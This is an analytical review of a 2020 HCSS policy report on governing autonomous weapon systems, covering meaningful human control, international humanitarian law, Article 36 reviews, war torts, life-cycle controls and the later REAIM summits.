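# "Governing Autonomous Weapon Systems: Expanding the Solution Space" by Esther Chavannes, Klaudia Klonowska and Tim Sweijs

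## What the report is and the deadlock it responds to

*Governing autonomous weapon systems*, by Esther Chavannes, Klaudia Klonowska and Tim Sweijs, is a 39-page policy report on how states and companies can keep control of weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, published it in early 2020; HCSS's announcement, *New paper* (2020), is dated 3 February. Diplomats had by then discussed such weapons for more than five years without agreeing on binding rules. Much of the discussion focused on the phrase "meaningful human control". Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs doubted that this phrase was the best or only way to approach the problem, and looked for measures that governments could take while its meaning was still disputed.

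The Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence paid for the research under a framework agreement named PROGRESS. HCSS says that under this agreement it and the Clingendael Institute, another Dutch think tank, monitor the international order and analyse risks to Dutch national security for the two ministries. According to a disclaimer on the last page, the opinions are the authors' responsibility and are not endorsed by the ministries. The report is intended for the same ministries, Economic Affairs, and officials in like-minded governments. It is therefore advice to a client, a smaller state that cannot impose rules on the great powers, which probably explains much of its practical slant.

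Chavannes was a strategic analyst at HCSS and had already worked on the ethics of military robots. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a paper on that subject financed by the Dutch defence ministry, examined human control over a system's whole life cycle. Klonowska later took a doctorate on AI decision-support systems and the law of armed conflict, and is now a postdoctoral researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, according to her Just Security author profile (*Klaudia Klonowska*). Sweijs has a doctorate in war studies and is director of research at HCSS (HCSS, *Tim Sweijs*).

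In November 2019, Chavannes also spoke about military AI at the S&D Group's *S&D JURI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Ethical Aspects* at the European Parliament, where, HCSS reports, she urged lawmakers to write laws for the society they want as well as the one they have. In spring 2020 she told the newspaper *Reformatorisch Dagblad*, in an interview that HCSS excerpted, that leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine could be defensible if the machine acted predictably within ethical limits and international law, but she doubted that this would work in practice.

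### The weapons, the law and the forum

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) usually means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, also starts from the functions of selecting targets and applying force. States have no agreed definition, and experts draw the boundary in different places. In the *Reformatorisch Dagblad* article, one expert described weapons whose attack no human can stop after activation. Chavannes included weapons that operate by themselves while a human can still step in, but said these are not technically autonomous yet because they follow rules that people programmed beforehand.

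International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and take precautions, such as choosing the means of attack likely to harm civilians least. They must also refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check, before a new weapon reaches the battlefield, whether its use would be lawful (an Article 36 review).

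The main forum for talks on AWS is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses AWS under the convention, and in 2019 the member states endorsed 11 non-binding Guiding Principles. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so one state can hold up what all the others want. The rule still had this effect in November 2026, when the review conference failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

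Meaningful human control (MHC) is the idea that people must understand and influence a weapon enough to answer for the force it uses. Chavannes and colleagues judged that no other proposal had wider international support in 2020, and that MHC was also partly why the talks had stalled.

### Two causes of the stall

Chavannes and colleagues give two explanations for the deadlock. The participants interpret "meaningful human control" differently, and some important participants do not want to give up weapons that might later be useful. The introduction illustrates this with three great powers. China says it supports a ban on using autonomous weapon systems (AWS) but refuses to curb research and development. Russia's military chief of staff has talked about a possible robotised unit and interest in creating one. The United States encourages innovation in the field and argues that AWS could reduce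 civilian casualties.

All of these examples support the second explanation, and none depends on what MHC means. China could accept the strictest definition of human control over the use of a weapon and still object to limits on developing it. "Governing Autonomous Weapon Systems" does not mention the CCW's consensus rule either, though that rule allows one reluctant government to cause a deadlock for everybody. If unwillingness is the main obstacle, a better definition of MHC would not remove it. Reframing the discussion would not remove it either, unless that led to measures that need no great power's consent.

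HCSS's companion study, *Managing RAS* (robotic and autonomous systems), also attributes the difficulty to wide differences between countries' positions. Unlike Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs, it criticizes some politicians and campaigners for framing the issue in alarmist terms.

To explain the unwillingness, Chavannes and colleagues sort the motives for and against regulation into three groups.

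The ethical-legal group is uneasy about letting an algorithm decide to kill. This view is most common among civil society organisations, but many states, researchers and companies share it. Many of the non-state actors work through the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the report lists Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Pakistan and Venezuela among the states interested in a complete ban. More states prefer to rely on legal frameworks. They expect AWS to make targeting more accurate and reduce collateral damage, and they would regulate matters such as data quality and algorithmic bias. The United States argues along these lines.

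Political and economic motives give companies and governments reasons both for and against limits on AWS. Some technology firms have withdrawn from AWS projects to protect their reputation, but a promise not to build AWS does not cover the components, and firms have good commercial reasons to keep developing AI with both civilian and military uses. Smaller states that cannot compete with advanced armed forces push for stricter rules. Larger states profit from their domestic technology industries, and their publics are less and less tolerant of civilian casualties, which increases the demand for precision weapons. "Governing Autonomous Weapon Systems" concludes that these larger states may accept limits on use while resisting limits on research and development, which is China's declared position.

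The military-strategic arguments are that AWS may make it easier to start a war, since fewer soldiers' lives are at stake, and may speed up decisions until a conflict escalates faster than anyone intended. Advanced military technology is also becoming easier for non-state groups to obtain. A number of small and medium-sized countries want stricter rules for these reasons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Human Rights Watch and the Dutch peace organisation PAX do too, to a larger extent. The United States, France, the United Kingdom and China have already invested in related technology and are wary of their adversaries. Some of these states offer the 11 Guiding Principles in place of further regulation, which Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs interpret as a way to answer ethical concerns without slowing down useful military technology.

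The grouping works better for reasons than for countries, since a country can fall into more than one group. The United States appears both as a champion of IHL and as an investor with something to lose, and nobody can tell from its statements in Geneva which consideration weighs more. The report relies mostly on published positions and secondary literature, so its account of motives is a plausible interpretation of behaviour. Still, it helps explain why a legal argument about human control may not persuade a government mainly worried about a rival's arsenal.

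### One phrase, several meanings

The other explanation is the disagreement over MHC. Chavannes and colleagues compare what four organisations expect of it. Two are campaigning groups, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) and Article 36, which is named after the treaty article. The others are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and NATO. The report identifies the three elements that such bodies mention most often.

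| Element | ICRAC | Article 36 (organisation) | ICRC | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System functions | People can quickly suspend or abort the attack | The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent | The system is predictable and allows human intervention | The system presents its output in a comprehensive and meaningful way |
| System understanding | People can notice and react to changes that affect the analysis, the objective or the legitimacy of targets | People know what kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets and how it will apply force | People have enough information about the weapon and understand it | People have access to the sources of information and understand them |
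| Situational awareness | People have full awareness of the target area at the time of the specific attack | There is a clear military objective and a definition of possible unintended consequences | People understand the operating environment and how it interacts with the system | (blank) |

The differences have practical consequences for, say, a missile that homes in on a known type of radar and that nobody can recall after launch. Its makers might well show that it is predictable and reliable, and its users might know precisely what it will attack, so it could meet the first two conditions in the Article 36 column. It would fail ICRAC's first condition because no one can abort the attack. ICRAC's version requires a person to be watching at the time, whereas much of Article 36's can be settled before launch. The NATO column concerns the quality of the information that reaches the operator.

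The comparison is weak evidence about states, though. Three of the four columns come from bodies that are not governments or alliances of governments. The NATO column is based on a single paper by Mark Roorda about the alliance's targeting process, and one of its cells is empty. There is better evidence elsewhere in the text and its footnotes. The United States refers to an appropriate level of human judgement and the United Kingdom to an "intelligent partnership", and Australia told the GGE in 2019 that the term MHC did not adequately reflect the many practical controls that armed forces already use.

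States and experts also disagree on whether meaningful human control describes the whole process around a weapon, including its design, or only one stage, such as targeting. The same disagreement arose in a 2016 written exchange between the Dutch government and the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The green-left party GroenLinks objected that the government was content with control "in the wider loop", meaning human decisions in the process around the weapon. The party wanted at least control "on the loop", where a person supervises the weapon and can intervene.

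Commentators dispute how deep the disagreement over MHC goes. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, a commentary from West Point, argues that MHC is too imprecise to serve as a standard. Advocates of a treaty see much more common ground. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity* says MHC is widely understood to require technology that is understandable, predictable and limited in space and time. The comparison of the four organisations partly supports the advocates. Nearly every column includes some form of understanding and two include predictability, but none includes limits in space and time. There seems to be a shared core, with real disagreement about when a human must be able to act.

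Chavannes and colleagues have two doubts about how meaningful human control would work in practice, even if it were perfectly defined. First, people under cognitive strain reason automatically, overlook inconsistencies and look for confirmation of what they already believe. An operator is therefore inclined to accept a machine's recommendation, which reduces control to mere oversight. Second, as operations get faster, the operator may not have time to consider whether an attack is necessary, serves the objective and is proportionate.

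Both doubts are strongest when a human only approves the attack at the last moment. In the interview that HCSS excerpted, Chavannes said that if someone may only press a button in the final stage, there is really no human control left. In her view, an operator need not follow every step the system takes, but must understand what it will do within limits that people have set in advance. The doubts are much weaker for controls at the design or testing stage, where people have time to look for mistakes. Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs draw this conclusion when they discuss speed, and it leads them towards the wider, life-cycle reading of MHC rather than a rejection of the idea.

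### From scoping to applying

The full title ends with "from scoping to applying", which summarizes the report's proposed way out of the deadlock. Scoping means settling what the concepts mean and what they cover, which had occupied the diplomats. Applying means asking which controls could work at each stage of a weapon's life, from production to use, and who would have to put them in place. MHC remains one option among several. A defence ministry can write requirements into a contract or improve its Article 36 reviews now, without waiting for agreement in Geneva.

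Chavannes and colleagues take this approach so far that they never define AWS. They cite the Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs' 2015 advice on autonomous weapons but do not adopt its definition. They refer variously to AWS, lethal AWS, "fully autonomous" and "(semi-)autonomous" systems, and "related technologies". Yet they observe that unclear definitions hinder precise lawmaking.

The omission does little harm to part of their programme. IHL governs every weapon and Article 36 reviews cover every new one, so a lawyer can apply both without first deciding whether a system counts as autonomous. Chavannes similarly told the *Reformatorisch Dagblad* that the vagueness of the law of war is a blessing as well as a curse, since the law applies to whatever people invent. But a ban has to define which weapons it covers, as does any scheme that sets a stricter standard of liability for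 fully autonomous weapons than for semi-autonomous ones.

The gap also makes the report's own claims harder to test. In its 2016 answers to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch cabinet distinguished autonomous weapons that remain under meaningful human control when used responsibly from fully autonomous weapons that do not. Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs do not make this distinction, so it is unclear whether their conclusion that existing law is sufficient applies to a supervised missile-defence system, a weapon that nobody can call back, or both.

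## The options it collects and where each acts in a weapon's life

Before turning to remedies, Chavannes and colleagues draw from the literature four problems with the rules that already apply to autonomous weapon systems. The weapons may be unable to comply with international humanitarian law, they may escalate a conflict even if no side wants that, there may be no one accountable for the harm they do, and export controls may miss their components.

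### Four problems with the existing rules

Much of IHL relies on judgement in context. To tell a fighter from a civilian in a crowded city, a soldier has to consider what a person is doing, why, and how far that amounts to taking part in the hostilities. Programmers cannot easily turn this judgement into code. But if an AWS were more accurate than soldiers, the rule on precautions might even oblige a commander to use it. The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, ties conduct in war to the "public conscience", but it is so open to interpretation that governments can read it as prohibiting killing by machine or as requiring almost nothing. Article 36 reviewers judge a weapon before its use, but a system based on machine learning may later behave in ways that no trial revealed. It is also unclear whether reviewers must examine software that only helps to find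 targets.

Automated systems could escalate a conflict through speed and error. Two opposing systems can react to each other in ways that neither side predicted, and a defensive system that misreads a threat may fire first and put its owner in breach of the prohibition on the use of force. Chavannes and colleagues are most concerned about autonomy in nuclear forces.

Responsibility is hard to establish for both states and individuals. Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs and of people acting under its direction, instigation or control, but Chavannes and colleagues think it unclear who in the long chain from programmer to operator fits that description. A war crime generally requires that somebody acted wilfully, meaning intentionally or recklessly, and a machine has no intentions. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal had earlier pointed out that an operator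 who can override the weapon may prefer to do nothing, because a well-meant intervention that goes wrong could lead to prosecution.

Chavannes and colleagues overstate the criminal-law problem when they write that the use of these weapons inherently lacks an intention to cause harm. A commander who sends an AWS to kill the inhabitants of a village intends harm in the ordinary sense. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, on whose work they draw, accepts that criminal law fits such cases. In *War Torts* (2016), she locates the gap in accidents where nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. The problem of state responsibility also looks smaller than the report suggests. Crootof would attribute the weapon's actions to the state that fields it, and Pacholska (2022), in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law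 of state responsibility. Getting a state to pay is harder than establishing that it is responsible.

Export control is difficult because an AWS combines hardware and software, and many of its components also have civilian uses. The main existing instrument is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which participating states keep a common list of controlled arms and dual-use goods and voluntarily share information. Officials would have to keep adjusting that list, and cloud storage makes it unclear when a software transfer counts as an export.

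### Frameworks for control and accountability

The report sorts the remedies into frameworks, law and technology. The first framework is MHC, which Chavannes and colleagues expect to take the form of "if-then" rules that match the required human role to the situation. For example, a rule might require a person to approve every target if civilians are nearby, but allow a ship's defences to fire under supervision if the only targets are incoming missiles. Such rules would avoid the need for one standard that fits every weapon. States could put them into a new protocol to the CCW, but that would again require consensus. Time pressure and the human tendency to trust machines would make the rules harder to apply. A person or software would also have to recognise which situation applies, and the situation may change after launch.

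Australia's delegation offered another framework to the GGE in March 2019. Its "system of control" spreads responsibility over eight phases, from the policy and legal framework to the use of force. Armed forces can adapt the controls, and who is responsible for them, to the weapon and its surroundings, and can apply what they learn to earlier phases. After an accident, investigators would at least know who had been responsible for testing the software or training the operator. Procurement officials would also have to insist on realistic tests, and commanders would receive training in the ethics of using AWS.

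Chavannes and colleagues name no drawback here, but a list of controls does not establish how well each control must work. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) discusses the Australian approach as an attempt to connect broad principles with technical measurement. That requires a structure in which the principles apply, which the eight phases provide, and a legal standard against which performance can be tested. Australia relies partly on Article 36 reviews for that standard. Devitt and Copeland (2021) describe these reviews as Australia's means of keeping weapons within acceptable systems of control.

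### Legal options

A total ban would remove the argument over the Martens Clause, the risk that an AWS starts a fight, and the need to trace responsibility afterwards. But it is the hardest option to achieve because it needs a new treaty with wide support. Chavannes and colleagues also raise the objection that machines may one day select targets more accurately than people, in which case a ban would rule out a more lawful way of fighting.

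States can improve Article 36 reviews without a new treaty. Reviewers check whether a weapon complies with IHL and the state's other international obligations while engineers are still developing it, so they may catch faulty or biased software early. But governments have to build the review into their own procedures, for example in military manuals, and few have done so. A single review is also inadequate for software that keeps changing. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal warn that even routine maintenance can affect a system's output and that the effect of an update should not be left to chance.

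The most detailed legal proposal is for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong. For example, a driver who accidentally backs into another car has committed no crime but must pay for the damage. Crootof wants states to pay similarly for serious violations of IHL by their AWS, even unintended ones. Under a negligence standard, the victim would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the state would pay however careful it had been. Crootof prefers strict liability for AWS because victims could hardly ever prove where the fault lay. The economic argument for strict liability is that it gives even a careful state a reason to use a dangerous weapon less, whereas a negligence rule would let that state use it as often as it liked without paying for accidents.

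Chavannes and colleagues suggest strict liability for fully autonomous lethal weapons and negligence for semi-autonomous and non-lethal ones. They credit this division to Fuzaylova's *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability* (2019), though Crootof had already proposed a similar one, with negligence for non-autonomous or nonlethal weapons. How a weapon is classified affects what victims must prove. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its Aegis combat system had labelled the airliner a fighter jet. Crootof notes that Aegis was in a semi-autonomous mode and that the crew authorised the shot. Under the report's proposal, the families would have had to prove negligence. They might have succeeded, because there was hard data suggesting that the plane was no threat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8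 million without admitting fault, and Crootof suspects that states object less to paying than to accepting moral blame.

War torts apply only after the harm is done, although the prospect of paying damages may influence how states plan attacks. States would also have to bring tort law into international law, and the precedents are discouraging. Crootof reports that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent, so Crootof suggests a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims. Suing the manufacturer would also be difficult. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles. Peter Asaro,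 a philosopher of technology, told the Future of Life Institute that "you don't really have liability in war", and contrasted the people an army wrongly targets with the army itself, which could sue its supplier over a bad product.

Legal personhood for AWS is the weakest of the legal options. It would treat a weapon like a company, which can owe money and face claims in its own name. A committee of the European Parliament had proposed an "electronic" personhood for robots, mainly civilian ones, so that victims could claim compensation by showing that the robot's behaviour caused the damage. The idea had a mixed reception and would need new legislation. Chavannes and colleagues also find the comparison flawed, because an AWS can act without human agents and a company can't. It is also unclear what victims would gain. A weapon owns nothing, so somebody else would have to provide the money,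 and strict liability would make that party directly liable.

Contracts give governments some control over private firms that international law does not easily reach. The precedent is the Montreux Document, which recommends that states write respect for IHL and human rights into their contracts with private military and security companies. Chavannes and colleagues worry that the dry language of contract law makes it easier to deny or trivialise a possible war crime. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal had already described a practical drawback, which is that a contractor owes only what the contract contains. They also cite American court rulings that free a manufacturer from liability if the system met the buyer's conditions when it was ordered. A ministry that leaves out an important requirement may therefore have nobody to hold liable.

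### Technological options

Codes of conduct are meant to make engineers consider ethics and law while they design a system. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, has published principles for "ethically aligned design". Companies would have to turn such principles into working rules, for instance about flaws in training data. Chavannes and colleagues note that existing codes may not explain engineers' responsibilities when a system is autonomous. They recommend that contractors revise these codes as defence ministries set clearer requirements.

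Explainable AI is supposed to help operators understand a system's output. It needs advanced technical work and formal requirements from above, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already introducing it into military technology. The report's example is facial-recognition software that shows an operator a 99.9% certainty that an object looks like a face. This is a poor example because the figure gives the system's confidence without its reasons, and whether something is a face has little to do with whether the person may lawfully be attacked. Such a high number could also encourage the automatic acceptance that worries critics of MHC. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal give a better example, a method called Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, which explains individual predictions in terms that people can follow.

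A more ambitious proposal is to give AWS fixed goal functions. People would express the weapon's goals in a form a machine can compute, within legal, ethical and military limits, and the system could never change them. Policymakers, research institutes and private developers would have to work closely together. Chavannes and colleagues base this proposal on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. They write that AI researchers are "applying" orthogonality in military algorithms.

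That does not work, because the thesis is only a claim about what kinds of mind are possible. It offers no method for choosing good goals or making sure that a system has them. At most, if Bostrom is right, it answers the objection that a very capable machine would have to reject the goals people chose for it simply because it was intelligent. But on this view, a very capable weapon with terrible goals is just as possible. It may still be sensible for people to choose the goals, but programmers would have to express a judgement such as proportionality as a function. If they did this badly, the weapon would pursue the bad version until somebody corrected it.

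The "Ethical Governor", an idea associated with the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is a separate algorithm that checks a weapon's decisions without changing the weapon's design. It first tests whether an action complies with IHL, then whether it follows from the operational orders. If the action fails either test, the weapon cannot lock on to the target. Supporters argue that this could be faster and more effective than human review, and the same check could work for other military systems. Chavannes and colleagues object that programmers would still have to translate IHL into code. The check also depends on sensor data. If the weapon's camera mistakes a shovel for a rifle and the governor has no other source, it will assess the legality of attacking someone armed with a rifle.

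### The four-stage map

Chavannes and colleagues then arrange the options along a life cycle of production, proliferation, deployment and use. They do not define the stages, but presumably proliferation means the spread of weapons and components to new owners, and deployment means sending a weapon into the field before it attacks anything. Their chart shows the stages where each option certainly applies and those where it might. The table below is based on their descriptions of the options, which make most of the placements fairly clear.

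| Option | Main problem addressed | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| MHC | Several at once | From design to use, or targeting only, depending on the interpretation |
| System of control | Responsibility | From policy and design to use |
| Total ban | IHL, escalation, responsibility | Proliferation and use, possibly development |
| Article 36 review | IHL | Design and development |
| War torts | Responsibility | After use, with some effect on planning |
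| Legal personhood | Responsibility | After use |
| Contract terms | Control of private firms | Development, deployment and use |
| Codes of conduct | IHL | Design and development |
| Explainable AI | IHL, through better human understanding | Deployment and use |
| Fixed goal functions | IHL | Design, with effects in use |
| Ethical Governor | IHL | Deployment and use |

Chavannes and colleagues see an apparent gap on proliferation. The gap is serious because they had named export control as one of the four problems. None of their eleven options would reform export control, and only the ban is expressly aimed at proliferation. Escalation gets little more attention. Most of the proposals address lawful targeting or who answers for a mistake, the subjects lawyers and engineers had written most about.

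### One drone through all four stages

The report mentions in passing that a small civilian drone could become a weapon if someone added facial-recognition software and improved it for identifying targets. To follow that drone through the whole cycle, suppose one company sells camera drones to film-makers and another sells software that recognises faces at office entrances. A buyer combines the two, adds explosives and loads photographs of the people to be killed.

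During production, neither company is making a weapon. No state is developing or acquiring one, so nobody has to carry out an Article 36 review, and there is no defence contract to attach conditions to. A code of conduct might lead the software engineers to think about misuse, but they would not learn from it who the eventual buyer was.

At the proliferation stage, the drone crosses a border as a consumer product, and the software may simply be downloaded. Export officials can act only if the control list covers one of the parts and they notice the transfer. Two years before Australia presented its system of control, its Permanent Mission in Geneva warned in *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017) that such technology has no traceable precursor materials and could end up with armed groups.

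At deployment, the available options depend on the buyer. An army can use most of them. If the state is bound by Article 36, it must review the combined system when acquiring it, and commanders can set if-then rules, train the operators and install an Ethical Governor. Armies do use small drones in this way. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, mentions reports that Ukraine used Saker Scout quadcopters in limited strikes on Russian forces without human oversight. An armed group will probably use none of these options, and no ministry can force it to.

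In use, the software finds a match and the drone attacks. Explainable AI could show an operator, if one is watching, why the system matched the face, but not whether the man has surrendered or was ever a fighter. If the group deliberately put a civilian on its list, the people responsible can be prosecuted under criminal law, provided someone catches them. If the software picked the wrong man, war torts would help his family only if a state were legally responsible for the attack, and Crootof concedes that attribution is more complicated when the user is not a state. None of the options applies at the point when a private buyer turns two lawful products into a weapon. A ban could make that weapon illegal, but someone would still have to detect it.

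### Other ways to divide the cycle

Other HCSS publications divide the life cycle differently. In 2019, Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal used five stages: design, manufacturing, testing, operation and decommissioning. Their scheme is better for checking quality because testing has its own stage. Including decommissioning also helps in thinking about proliferation, since an army that sells its old systems passes the risks on to the buyer. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal considered this a matter for arms control. The four-stage map has no place for such resales. Current Australian policy, set out in the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), applies from research to decommissioning.

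HCSS's later summary of its research on military robots, *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* (Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues, 2021), has only three stages: development, integration and use. Rademaker and colleagues were interested in how an army takes over a system from its supplier and learns to work with it, so they no longer treat proliferation as a separate stage. They acknowledge in a footnote that this linear sequence is a simplification, because stages often recur or overlap. The overlap matters particularly for the reviews. When an army updates the recognition software of a drone already in the field, the drone is in production and in use at the same time, and a lawyer has to decide whether it now counts as a new weapon.

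## The case for applying existing law and setting standards

Chavannes and colleagues consider improving the existing rules the most feasible of the legal options they collected, and they do not expect a new treaty to be the main way forward. They advise the Dutch government to clarify and obey the law that already applies and translate it into technical standards and contracts.

### The argument

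Autonomous weapons are already subject to IHL and to other international and domestic law on exports, proliferation and technical standards. Much of this other law addresses the effects of new technology, including unforeseen ones, whatever the specific application. A rule about one particular technology would need revision whenever engineers found another way to do the same thing.

It is also too early for precise new rules, because nobody knows yet what the technology will be able to do, which makes it hard to define. Many states resist new agreements that might inhibit innovation. States also need time to develop the trust that an agreement requires, and companies and armed forces continue to build the systems in the meantime.

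A treaty also binds states, but private firms develop much of the technology. Governments can set requirements for their own suppliers through contracts, and standards also reach firms that never sell to an army. The report gives the example of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where China was leading the drafting of facial recognition standards. Because armed forces depend on commercial suppliers, ITU standards for civilian cameras may end up being used in weapons. A government that only waits for a treaty leaves such decisions to others. This seems the best part of the argument, because it holds even if states eventually conclude a treaty.

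The argument about compensating victims is much weaker. Chavannes and colleagues write that until states trust each other enough to agree on rules, states "can be made to comply" with compensation mechanisms, but they don't say who would make states comply. The mechanism they have in mind, war torts, would itself require new international law.

### The expert session

The recommendations are based on a literature review and one expert session, which HCSS held on 2 December 2019. About twenty legal, military, political and technology experts from ministries, armed forces, NGOs, industry and research institutions discussed a position paper that became the report's chapters on problems, options and the life cycle. HCSS divided them into groups with mixed backgrounds and mainly asked whether there were other options and which ones looked feasible given the main actors' interests.

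An annex lists more detailed questions the groups had to consider, such as what they meant by regulation, which steps of the life cycle require human control and which require only oversight, and whether any stage was left uncovered. HCSS's experts then analysed the conclusions.

Such a session is useful for finding practical problems. A military lawyer may know that a review procedure does not work, and an engineer may know that nobody can build a proposed safeguard. Mixed groups also make it harder for one profession to ignore the others' objections. But twenty invited people cannot show what experts in general believe. HCSS does not name the participants or report how many agreed with each point, and it attributes the central claim about existing law only to "many participants". The participants also started from HCSS's list of options, which probably made it easier to comment on those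 options than to think of others. The session is even weaker evidence of what China, Russia or the United States would accept, since HCSS mentions no participants from those governments.

Readers also cannot easily separate what the participants said from what HCSS concluded. The organisers asked about uncovered stages and the feasibility of each option, but the resulting insights include no further discussion of the proliferation gap and no ranking of the options.

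### Five insights and ten recommendations

Chavannes and colleagues argue that existing law is adequate but governments need to clarify how it applies to specific technologies. They see the main opportunity in compliance, particularly in persuading more states to carry out Article 36 reviews. They also argue that the role of private firms calls for non-legal measures as well, including technical safeguards and codes of conduct. These codes are manuals that list technical requirements for a given military objective and state who is responsible for what.

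The fourth insight is that the Netherlands and like-minded countries can set good standards at home and then promote them internationally. The fifth is that policymakers need to understand the technology better, partly because outsourcing has moved expertise into companies.

Chavannes and colleagues address their ten recommendations, five domestic and five international, to three ministries together. They associate Foreign Affairs with arms control and international cooperation, Defence with developing technology within legal and ethical limits, and Economic Affairs with industry standards. The table groups the recommendations on that basis, though several concern more than one ministry.

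| Ministry | At home | Internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Check compliance with IHL and update guidelines on how it applies; keep testing systems for the conditions of use; connect military personnel with contractors and policymakers | Share what it learns from applying the rules and standards |
| Economic Affairs, with Defence | Define what the technology is for and write guidelines for companies' codes of conduct | Bring Dutch standards into international ones; form a coalition that promotes standards and shares the cost of checking technology |
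| Foreign Affairs | (none of its own) | Clarify how existing law applies and promote Article 36 reviews; support an international community of technical and legal experts |
| All three | Work regularly with researchers and the military, and hire technical staff where necessary | (none) |

A small state could do most of this. Sharing the cost of testing is especially practical, because a country that buys only a few systems can hardly afford to test each one thoroughly. However, the recommendations contain no deadlines or budgets, and it would be hard to tell later whether a ministry had followed an instruction such as "lead by example".

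### Whether existing law is enough

Chavannes and colleagues themselves report that only a few states have formalised Article 36 reviews, and that even the Netherlands, which has, struggles to adapt its procedure to AWS. They blame unclear guidelines and a lack of political will. They add that states which ignore the rules continue their research and production while others fall behind. It therefore seems odd to call the law sufficient.

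The best reply is that a law can be adequate even if many states disregard it. A new treaty would depend on the same governments, and those that neglect their reviews today might not join it or might ignore it too. This is a good answer where the problem is a lack of political will.

Applying existing law is not a good answer to the Dutch case, where the state is willing but still has difficulty. When a supplier updates a drone's recognition software, reviewers need to know how large a change requires another review and how many errors they may accept. Article 36 specifies neither. If states agree on an answer, they have in effect made a new rule, even if they call it a clarification. If each state decides for itself, the same drone may pass in one country and fail in another. Existing law may therefore be sufficient as a set of principles, but reviewers and engineers need more detail.

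The full text partly acknowledges this. It states that existing regulations "are considered" to provide sufficient depth, but immediately adds that this sentence needs further specification. The online summary by HCSS goes further than one session with twenty experts can justify. It states that the study has "identified that the current regime is sufficient" to address the risks and threats of AWS, although further efforts should strengthen it.

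### Exports and coalitions

None of the ten recommendations deals directly with export control, although proliferation is the gap that the life-cycle map shows. Chavannes and colleagues do count export controls among the existing regimes, so their advice to clarify and promote those regimes covers export controls in principle. They might also argue that officials can hardly stop software at a border, and that it is better to influence products before anyone sells them.

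But a technical standard does little to keep a product away from a dangerous buyer. Better facial-recognition software might even be more useful to an armed group. The omission is a weakness, particularly in advice to a foreign ministry whose interest in the subject is arms control.

A coalition of willing states can govern its own members and influence the market, but it cannot legally bind the powers that caused the stall. If several countries demand the same tests, a supplier may prefer to build one product that passes them all and sell it elsewhere too. This effect is probably strongest for components with civilian uses. It is weak for a weapon that a great power develops for its own forces. Large states can also use standards to influence the market, as the ITU example shows.

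### The REAIM summits

Since 2023 the Netherlands has tried something close to the coalition approach, but for military AI in general, including software that only advises commanders. It leads a series of summits with South Korea on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). There is no direct evidence that the 2020 report prompted the summits. Each summit produced a non-binding text for states to endorse. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, compares the support for each text.

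| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February | No | No |

In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Several delegates told Waldersee, who wrote the story for Reuters, that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 names. Russia, India and Israel are not on it.

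France and the United Kingdom did sign, however. In 2020, Chavannes and colleagues listed both among the states that had invested in the technology and were reluctant to regulate its production. Ukraine, which is using drones in its current war, also signed. So the coalition includes countries with a stake in the technology, although a voluntary text constrains them little.

REAIM's *Pathways to Action* is close to what the 2020 report recommended. It asks states to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, include testing requirements in procurement, and train personnel before they use a system. It favours attention to responsible use from the earliest planning to decommissioning. It also suggests that states share their methods for legal reviews where national security permits, which would help with the Dutch difficulty. But these ideas were common in the field by then, and the resemblance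 does not establish that anyone took them from Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs.

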